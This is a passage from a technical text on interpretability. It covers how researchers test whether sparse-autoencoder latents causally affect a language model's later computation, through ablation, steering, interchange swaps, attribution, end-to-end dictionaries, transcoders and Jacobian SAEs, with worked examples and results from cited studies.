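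None of these controls involves the layers after the activation. Suppose the faint trace of legal text in the first example arises only in the trained network. Its latent could then be absent from random networks, appear with every seed and every real signal, disappear when the researcher shuffles the labels, and follow the topic even after controlling for position and source. The next layer would still use only the grammar, and ablating the latent would change nothing.

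## Testing whether a feature matters to the network's later computation

Researchers test whether later layers use a latent by changing what it contributes and running the rest of the network. The common tests are ablation, steering, swapping a latent's value between two inputs, and attribution. They support increasingly detailed claims, but each needs its own baselines, and a latent can pass any of them for the wrong reason.

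### The four tests

Let g(x) be a measure of the network's output when the later layers start from the activation x. It might be a token's *logit*, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. Ablation removes latent i at the value it naturally has on an input:

g(x − fᵢdᵢ) − g(x)

Removing anything from an activation may disturb the network, so researchers should also test the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same size. This baseline is easy to beat because a random direction in Gemma 2 2B is nearly orthogonal to any particular direction the later layers use. A harder baseline is to remove latents of similar frequency and strength from a plain SAE, which also shows whether the auxiliary signal added anything. If the network runs on the reconstruction x̂, researchers should compare x̂ − fᵢdᵢ with x̂, because comparing it with x would include the reconstruction error.

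*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows why it helps to use more than one baseline. Removing a probe's direction from layer 20 of a language model changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE latents closest to that direction changed it on 6.8%, about ten times the 0.7% for random latents. But removing another 16 latents, chosen because the output was also sensitive to them, changed it on 12.1%.

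Steering adds a step of size s along the latent's direction:

g(x + s·dᵢ) − g(x)

The baselines are the same step along a random direction and along a plain SAE's directions. The step size matters a lot. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of features at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model never responded within the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on the tested inputs, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a given context. It warns that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. This caution also applies to the steering results for Temporal SAEs and to the pushes along Persistent and turn-averaged latents.

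In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher gives input B the value that the latent has on input A:

g(x_B + (fᵢ(x_A) − fᵢ(x_B))·dᵢ) − g(x_B)

Both swapped values occur naturally, although their combination with the rest of the activation may not. If the latent stands for topic, swapping its value between a biology text and a legal text should change the topic of the continuation but not its grammar. Swapping it between two texts on the same topic should change very little. A third baseline is to swap the whole activation, which requires no learned direction.

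Attribution estimates the effect from the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with each entry of the activation:

fᵢdᵢ · ∇g(x)

If g is a later latent, the same formula estimates how much an earlier latent affects it. One backward pass gives estimates for every latent in a layer, but they can be badly wrong when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is 1 whenever v exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. At v = 4 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, yet removing v changes the output from 1 to 0. Researchers should therefore check a sample of the estimates with real ablations and compare them with estimates for random directions.

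Attribution can also reveal that a strongly active feature works against the output it seems to represent. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that activations in the late layers of a vision model represented the image's class better with depth. But the most active features in those layers tended to work against that class, while other components supported it.

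### How a topic latent can pass

In the earlier example, the activation was x = ua + vb, with topic u and operation v. Suppose the later layers compute y = b · x, so the output depends only on the operation. The first text has u = 2 and v = 1. The second text, used for the swap, has u = 0 and v = 1, so it differs only in topic. As before, each latent's value is the activation's component along that latent's direction.

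| Change in y | Topic latent (a) | Halfway latent | Operation latent (b) | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | – |
| Steering, step of 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | – |
| Swap with the second text | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The pure topic latent fails every test, as it should. The halfway latent, with direction (a + b)/√2, has a cosine of 0.71 with b, so steering along it moves the output by 0.71 of the step. If a researcher had labelled it "topic", the label would seem to have passed. Ablating it has a larger effect on this text than ablating the operation latent. Attribution doesn't help, because the output is linear and the estimates match the ablations exactly, apart from the sign.

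Only the swap reveals the problem. The two texts have the same operation, so swapping the whole activation leaves the output unchanged. But swapping the halfway latent changes the output by −1, because the latent responds to the difference in topic along a and turns part of it into a change along b.

A much smaller mixture, like the one in the legal text example, can also mislead. With the earlier variances of 1 and 2, a latent with the direction 0.98a + 0.2b correlates at 0.96 with the topic. Steering along it moves the output by 0.2 of the step, nearly ten times the typical result for a random direction in Gemma 2 2B (about 0.02).

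### The subspace patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a similar effect in GPT-2. The experiments used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS trains a direction so that swapping the activation's component along it changes the output as intended.

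They warn that DAS can combine a *disconnected* direction, which differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect later layers, with an unrelated *dormant* direction, which could affect later layers but doesn't differ between the inputs. In the swap above, a is disconnected and b is dormant.

Their smallest example is a network whose three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Suppose the input is 1 and the swapped-in value comes from an input of 5. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The swap looks perfect, although the first unit has no connection to the output and the second is normally always 0.

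For the test on GPT-2, the researchers used sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. GPT-2 has to name the recipient, whose name appears only once. The variable of interest is whether that name comes first or second. The researchers trained one direction in the hidden units of layer 8's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and another in the *residual stream* (the running total to which every layer adds its output). Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

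The table shows how far each swap reduced the right name's lead in logits. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What the swap replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the next step of the computation. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The effect of the residual-stream direction hardly depended on the part that is not read by the three attention heads that do most of the task. This direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads were most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream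 and checking how the rest of the network produces and reads a direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the check for a disconnected part to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal. With the unit's disconnected part removed, the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%. Rescaling the remaining part to length one restores the full effect for both directions. So in this network the check can't identify the faithful direction, with or without rescaling.

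Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components often contribute to one answer.

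Wu and colleagues' measurements largely agree with those of Makelov and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the swap worked 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. The two groups mainly disagree about whether the MLP direction is an artefact or reflects how the network spreads information across its units. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two meaningful parts that cancel out, but think this is unlikely, partly because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate.

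In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general way to judge such results by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping the whole. In the two-variable example, the halfway latent contributes −1 and the orthogonal direction, (a − b)/√2, contributes +1, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates a concept better.

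This also happens in the residual stream. Across six small models and 78 tasks, directions trained with the usual DAS objective had significantly larger effects than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or when another part of the sentence was swapped too. Most of those effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. More than half of the total excess came from changes in attention, because a learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the altered one.

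The training objective seems to cause much of the excess. Just before the output, DAS trained to maximize the new answer's probability had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of replacing the input, the median difference was only 3.0%. The excess remained when they used pairs of sentences that differed only in grammatical number, so a second feature that changed with the target can't explain it.

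### Flexible maps can match any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable along fixed directions. A more flexible method could transform the activation with any invertible function φ, replace some of the transformed values, and then undo the transformation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on φ, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for the same task under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs keep different activations and that the network can produce every output from the layers involved.

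A sufficiently flexible φ can act as a lookup table, even if the network never computes the algorithm's intermediate value. It identifies the input from the activation, outputs the intermediate value the algorithm would have for that input, and, after a swap, returns an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues tested this by measuring how often swaps produced the output an algorithm predicted. On the task with two names, flexible maps reached 100% on language models with random weights. They also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map required contains some information about the network.

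A latent in an ordinary SAE has one fixed direction, which leaves much less room for this kind of matching. The risk is greater when a dictionary's encoder or decoder contains powerful extra networks, and the control with random networks should then include the swaps.

### Input features and output features

Some latents respond reliably to an input but work poorly for changing the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov score these two properties separately. They find the tokens that a latent's direction would promote if it went straight to the output. The *input score* measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the *output score* measures how well they match what changes in the output when the latent is used for steering.

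Latents with high output scores steered much better than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the desired concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing latents only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer.

The token order, topic labels and pairs of texts used to train guided dictionaries all describe the input. These signals reward latents for responding to the right text but not for affecting the output, so we should expect the latents to score better on input tests than on output tests. A low output score doesn't mean that the training signal imposed the latent, though. An early layer may detect a word so that later layers can work out the sentence's grammar, and the effect on the output may then involve entirely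 different words.

### Does a latent have the same effect every time?

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a latent's effect varies between contexts. They used ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared two groups of latents:

- *Value-like* latents are tied to stored facts. The researchers selected them with RAVEL, as latents that help change a city's country.
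- *Pointer-like* latents seem to support an operation, such as copying a random word or applying a made-up rule from the prompt. The researchers chose latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, with a similar requirement across different sets of prompts.

One of the four tasks for pointer-like latents, translation, combines an instruction in the prompt with stored knowledge.

The researchers first removed all of a task's pointer-like latents at once, using only examples that the model normally answers correctly. For every task and SAE, this reduced accuracy more than removing random sets of the same size, matched for frequency and strength. Removing nine TopK latents reduced accuracy on one task to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% for the random sets. The smallest drop was 4.3 percentage points, for five ReLU latents on a copying task.

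They then removed latents one at a time in up to 64 contexts. Each removal gives a vector Δ, which holds the change in every token's logit. To see whether the vectors agree, they calculated the average cosine between those from different contexts:

C = [1/(n(n − 1))] · Σ cos(Δⱼ, Δₖ)

where n is the number of contexts and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different ones. If C is 1, removing the latent always moves the same tokens in the same proportions. A low value has several possible causes, so the researchers also checked whether the vectors formed a few clusters or varied along only a few dimensions.

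| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Opposite or several distinct directions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Other low-dimensional pattern | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse or unclassifiable | 233 | 6,620 | 718 | 1,211 |

A single consistent direction was very rare in both groups. Value-like latents had low-dimensional effects more often than the other group, in 14% to 36% of cases depending on the SAE. These figures leave out value-like latents with fewer than eight usable contexts.

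The pointer-like latents clearly matter to the tasks, even though their effects are diffuse. A latent that helps to copy words should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Suppose it adds 2 to the logit of whichever word the model has to copy, and there are 100 equally common words. Its average effect on any one word's logit is then only 0.02. A test that requires the same tokens to change every time would reject this latent but might accept one for a topic, which has a stable vocabulary. Such a test would therefore favour topics over operations, much as a consistency loss does.

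The study covers one layer of one model, and most latents in both groups fell into the last row of the table. The researchers may also have classed some latents as pointer-like that are active at almost every answer, whatever the task. The random sets control for frequency and strength on this task, but they don't show that these latents would be unimportant elsewhere.

### Why finding no effect is ambiguous

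Ablating a feature may leave the output unchanged because the network has another copy of the information. Suppose the network stores the operation along two directions, with values v₁ and v₂ that are normally equal and positive, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, while removing both reduces it to zero.

Real networks seem to have much of this redundancy. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used the task with two names to study latents in layer 9 of GPT-2 that were selective for particular names. Removing one of them reduced the right name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Yet removing 15 such latents together left 98% of the answers correct, so counting correct answers would have missed the effect of a single latent.

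The choice of dictionary also affects the result. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed latents that respond to a single word and measured that word's logit. The logit fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary, but often only slightly. The average drop was 0.06 for ordinary nouns and 0.52 for numbers. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank 96% to 98% of the time. Latents from other dictionaries for the same base model were harder to replace. A null result for one LlamaScope latent could therefore reflect how that dictionary divides information.

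A third possibility is that the effect comes later. A topic may hardly influence the next word but help to choose a technical term 200 tokens further on. To detect this, a researcher can keep the text fixed and add up the changes in the predictions over many later tokens:

Σₖ KL(pₜ₊ₖ ‖ p̃ₜ₊ₖ)

Here p and p̃ are the predicted probabilities with and without the latent, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much they differ. If the divergence is 0.05 at the next token and 0.001 at each of the following 500, the later effects add up to 0.5, ten times the immediate effect.

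Context features need particular care because they are active at many tokens. If a researcher removes a topic latent at only one token of a 200-token passage, the network can still get the topic from other tokens. Removing the latent wherever it is active is better, though the network may still recompute the topic from the words. A small effect may also be hard to distinguish from noise, so every test with a null result needs a *positive control*, a latent of similar strength and frequency whose effect the researcher already knows. If the test misses that effect too, its null result doesn't show that the other latent is unused.

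### A decision procedure

A latent's fit to the signal and its effect on the output answer different questions, so one shouldn't compensate for the other in a combined score. The effect should also be specific:

specificity = change in the outputs that the label predicts / change in other outputs

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports contrasting results for two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. In Geneformer, removing a latent changed the outputs related to its label 23 times as much as unrelated outputs, on average. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 tested latents reached 2. A researcher who measured only the total change in outputs would have missed this difference.

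For a latent from a guided dictionary, the tests can follow this order:

1. Write down which outputs should change if the label is right, on which inputs, and which outputs should stay the same.
2. Measure the latent's fit to the signal on new texts, and check whether a similar latent appears when α is zero.
3. Ablate the latent at its natural values wherever it is active, and measure the changes at the next token and later ones. Compare them with the effects of random directions of equal size and of matched latents from a plain SAE.
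4. If there is an effect, calculate its specificity. Then swap the latent's value between inputs that differ only in the labelled variable, and compare the result with a swap of the whole activation.
5. If there is no effect, run a positive control, remove groups of similar latents together, and try other output measures.

Steering can help to suggest what a latent does, but the decision shouldn't depend on it.

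| Fit to the signal | Effect at natural values | Specific effect | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | The network uses the variable on inputs like these |
| High | Yes | No | The latent includes something else that the network uses |
| High | No, and the positive control works | – | The latent is imposed if it is absent at α = 0, and otherwise merely unused |
| Low | Yes | – | The network uses the latent, but the signal's category is the wrong label |
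| Low | No | – | There is no evidence for the latent or its label |

The latent with the direction 0.98a + 0.2b would do well at first. Its correlation with the topic is 0.96, and ablating it has nearly ten times the effect of removing a random direction. But swapping the latent between two texts that differ only in topic changes the output by about 0.2 per unit of difference in topic, while swapping the whole activation changes nothing. This puts the latent in the second row. If the researcher then removes the operation's component from the latent's direction, the remaining topic latent has no effect and moves to the third row.

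## Guiding the dictionary by the network's own computation

Researchers usually test a latent's effect on later layers after training, but they can also build that effect into the training. The signal then comes from the network itself, so nobody has to write labels, collect pairs or assume that important variables change slowly. (Persistent SAEs learn each latent's timescale, but their loss still depends only on the activations.)

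### Preserving the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting predictions p̂ with the original predictions p:

L = KL(p̂ ‖ p) + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

The loss no longer includes the reconstruction error. In the earlier calculation with a topic u and an operation v, the loss did not depend on which of them the later layers used, but here it does. Suppose there is room for one latent, and squared error in the output stands in for KL. If the output is u, a topic latent leaves an error of 0 and an operation latent leaves 1. If the output is v, a topic latent leaves an error of 2 and an operation latent leaves 0.

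Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 that increase the network's prediction loss by similar amounts.

| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With equal numbers of active latents, both end-to-end versions raised the prediction loss less than 45% as much as the plain SAE did, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

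However, the purely end-to-end SAE made the activations in every later layer much less like the originals, and different random seeds gave quite different features. The network was apparently reaching similar predictions through different computations. The three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, with hidden units (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, shows why the loss allows this. When x is 1, a latent along the true activation, (0.71, 0, 0.71), must have a value of 1.41 to produce the correct output. A latent along (0, 0.89, 0.45) produces the same output with a value of only 0.45, so its sparsity penalty is less than a third as large. The loss is therefore lower for a direction that relies mostly on the second unit, which is always zero in the original network.

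The third version in the table discourages such detours by also penalising reconstruction errors in all the later layers. Its errors in those layers were very similar to the plain SAE's, and its features were again consistent across seeds. But it also rewards a dictionary for preserving variables that pass through many layers without affecting the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may favour less important features.

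In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trains an SAE in the usual way and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, weighted to equal the reconstruction error. This takes much less compute than full end-to-end training. It closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss and usually matched the full method, although it did worse with only 20 active latents. A rank-2 adjustment to the finished SAE gave more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that plain training already finds meaningful features and leaves an error that is easy to correct. If so, a large improvement in prediction loss doesn't imply that the plain dictionary had the wrong features. On SAEBench, probing and RAVEL scores improved for ReLU SAEs, while SCR, which Chanin considers unreliable, got worse.

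The same divergence is also used for evaluation. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses it to check how well sparse features preserve the output, and measures causal importance by how much the divergence increases after an ablation. An end-to-end dictionary is trained on this divergence, so it no longer provides the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued. Braun and colleagues reply that a good explanation should account for the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

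### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the reconstruction loss but change which latents may be active. Instead of ranking latents by their candidate values zᵢ, as TopK does, their gradient SAE ranks them by

zᵢ·(1 + β·|dᵢ · ∇ℓ(x)|)

where ℓ is the network's prediction loss. Suppose two latents have candidate values of 3 and 2, the gradient along their directions is 0.1 and 1, and β is 1. Their scores are 3.3 and 4, so the smaller but more influential latent comes first. The motivation is that equally large changes to an activation can differ in their effect on the loss by as much as a factor of 1,000.

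On GPT-2, the gradient SAEs preserved predictions slightly better than TopK SAEs. With 32 active latents per token, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were permanently inactive, compared with 43% for TopK. Steering with a gradient SAE latent raised the probability of the tokens its direction points towards by more than five times as much, on average, as steering with a TopK latent. This test resembles the training signal, which favours influential directions. But the strongest latents of the two methods were about equally strong, and the gradient SAEs had fewer ineffective ones. This suggests that training didn't produce unnaturally powerful directions.

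The formula also gives the encoder information that the network doesn't have, because the prediction loss depends on the word that actually comes next. After "The capital of France is", the same activation can produce different codes depending on whether the text continues with "Paris" or "a". A latent that seems to predict the next word may therefore do so only because the encoder had access to that word.

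### Imitating a component

A *transcoder* reads a component's input and predicts its output. The component is usually an MLP, and the loss in Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, is

L = ‖MLP(x) − (Df + c)‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

where the encoder computes f from x. This makes it easier to trace computations. The direct contribution of latent i to latent j in a later layer is fᵢ·(dᵢ · eⱼ), where eⱼ is the direction that latent j's encoder reads. The second factor is the same for every text, so researchers can study a connection without choosing examples. The gain had little cost in interpretability: in a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports generally higher interpretability scores for transcoders at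 the same reconstruction loss.

Matching a component's outputs doesn't guarantee matching its mechanism. In a preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) starts with a network that outputs the absolute value of each input entry. For each entry, the network has one unit for positive values and one for negative values, and transcoders normally find these units. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs the same vector, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent for that vector, although the network doesn't treat it specially, because one active latent could replace three.

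At the repeated vector, the outputs agree but the *Jacobians* differ. A Jacobian records how quickly each output changes with each input. In the network, raising the first entry slightly changes only the first output, whereas the memorising latent changes all three. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

which training can estimate cheaply with random vectors. The memorising latent disappeared, although the directions of some other latents were still slightly off.

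The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model whose MLPs each keep only 8 of their 8,192 neurons active per token, using children's stories as data. Each MLP's output is therefore a sparse sum of known vectors, as an SAE assumes. The average cosine between a true vector and its nearest learned direction was 0.47 for an SAE and 0.71 for a transcoder. The transcoder did better, but its average is still far from a perfect match. It has the same form as these MLPs, which could have favored it, but it kept its lead when the researchers changed its sparsity rule.

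*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that many transcoder latents in ordinary models are close copies of single neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, these copies made up roughly half of the active latents in late layers. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron copies alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other latents together gave 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders of about 256,000 latents with two seeds. Only 20,400 latents had a close match in the other run, and 12,600 of those were neuron copies. In their TopK runs, the latents that weren't neuron copies stayed fairly close to their random starting directions.

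In both studies, transcoders recovered neurons better than anything else. The remaining latents can still be useful. Transcoders had a latent for about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, while single neurons detected almost none. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network represents such features. Their Jacobian comparison covers only small changes, and the starting point of training also matters. When they started the encoders at neuron directions, the share of latents resembling a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

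The latents of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs, which gives it more freedom to depart from the network's mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows on a small logical network that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produces the same outputs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) combines the first and third designs by training transcoders on the output divergence. It also describes a check with three tests. Researchers can replace every MLP with a transcoder that receives the original activations, replace every MLP and let errors accumulate, or replace one MLP at a time. If each transcoder computes what its MLP does, all three tests should give similar results.

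### Making the links sparse

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on an MLP's input x and another on its output y. They add a penalty on the links between the two sets of latents:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²)·Σᵢⱼ |∂sᵢ/∂fⱼ|

Here f is the input code, s is the output code, and k is the number of active latents on each side. With k = 32, at most 1,024 links can be nonzero at any token, which keeps the calculation feasible. In one test, training a pair took 72 minutes and training a single ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

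This signal can help recover a variable that a consistency loss can't. Suppose again that the later computation uses only the sum u + v. With separate latents for u and v, each has a link of 1 to the output, for a total of 2. With one latent along the sum and another along the difference, the links are 1.41 and 0, for a total of 1.41. Both pairs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the second pair, which includes the sum that the network uses.

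On Pythia models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of strong links while barely affecting reconstruction or interpretability scores. Farnik and Lawson, who had also worked on Heap and colleagues' study of random networks, ran the same kind of control here. Even with ordinary SAEs, the links were sparser in trained networks than in random ones, and the penalty widened the difference. This difference is better evidence of learned structure than a label score, which was often similar for trained and random networks. It doesn't validate each latent, though, and there seems to be no comparable test for end-to-end SAEs.

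Like attribution, a Jacobian can fail to capture the effect of a larger change. Farnik and colleagues tested this by lowering input latents by 1, compared with their median value of 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly in 97.7% of cases. However, the relationships between latents were more often linear than in ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to select for latents with simple relationships, much as Menon and colleagues' causal signal did.

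*SCALAR* (2025) later extended the method to whole MLP blocks, including the connection that carries the input past the MLP. The usual normalisation step complicates the Jacobian by making every entry depend on all the others, so the paper derives a formula for a substitute called DyT. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) argues that penalties of this kind remain practical for large models if researchers calculate the links only for active latents.

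### What the researcher still chooses

The table compares these signals with token order, labels and pairs.

| Signal | What it rewards | False latent it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Token order | Codes that stay similar within a text and differ between texts | A marker of source or position that looks like a topic |
| Labels | Values that predict the label | A correlate of the label |
| Pairs | Whatever the pairs change, or whatever they hold fixed | Several properties that vary together, under one name |
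| Output distribution | Unchanged predictions | A direction that produces the right output by another route |
| Gradients | Directions that strongly affect the prediction loss | A latent that depends on the next word of the text |
| A component's output | Accurate imitation | A shortcut for common inputs |
| Sparse links | Few and weak connections | A mixture that suits one component only |

The last four signals contain no list of human concepts, and the output loss does not reward learning a variable that never affects the output, such as the faint trace of legal text in the first example. But the researcher still chooses the layer, the text and the measure of output.

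The choice of layer matters because different layers may use different variables. In the restaurant bill example, one MLP might use only the total, while a later one uses the cost of the drinks to work out a tax on alcohol. Sparse links at the first MLP favour latents for the total and the difference, not the cost of the drinks.

The text used to train the dictionary determines how much each feature counts. Suppose one feature changes the network's predictions by a divergence of 2 on one token in 100,000, and another changes them by 0.001 on one token in ten. Omitting the first adds 0.00002 to the average loss and omitting the second adds 0.0001, so a small dictionary will keep the second. But a researcher may care far more about the first if it is the network's response to a malicious instruction. Training the dictionary on enough texts with such instructions would reverse the order without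 changing the network.

A latent can preserve the network's next-word predictions and still misrepresent how the network makes them, so the causal tests are still necessary, preferably on the original activations and with a different output measure from the one used in training. Researchers could also use the decoy test with two readouts. Unlike a dictionary trained with a consistency loss, an end-to-end dictionary should change when they switch the readout and retrain. They should then compare the new latent's direction with the planted one, because the dictionary could produce the right output by another route.
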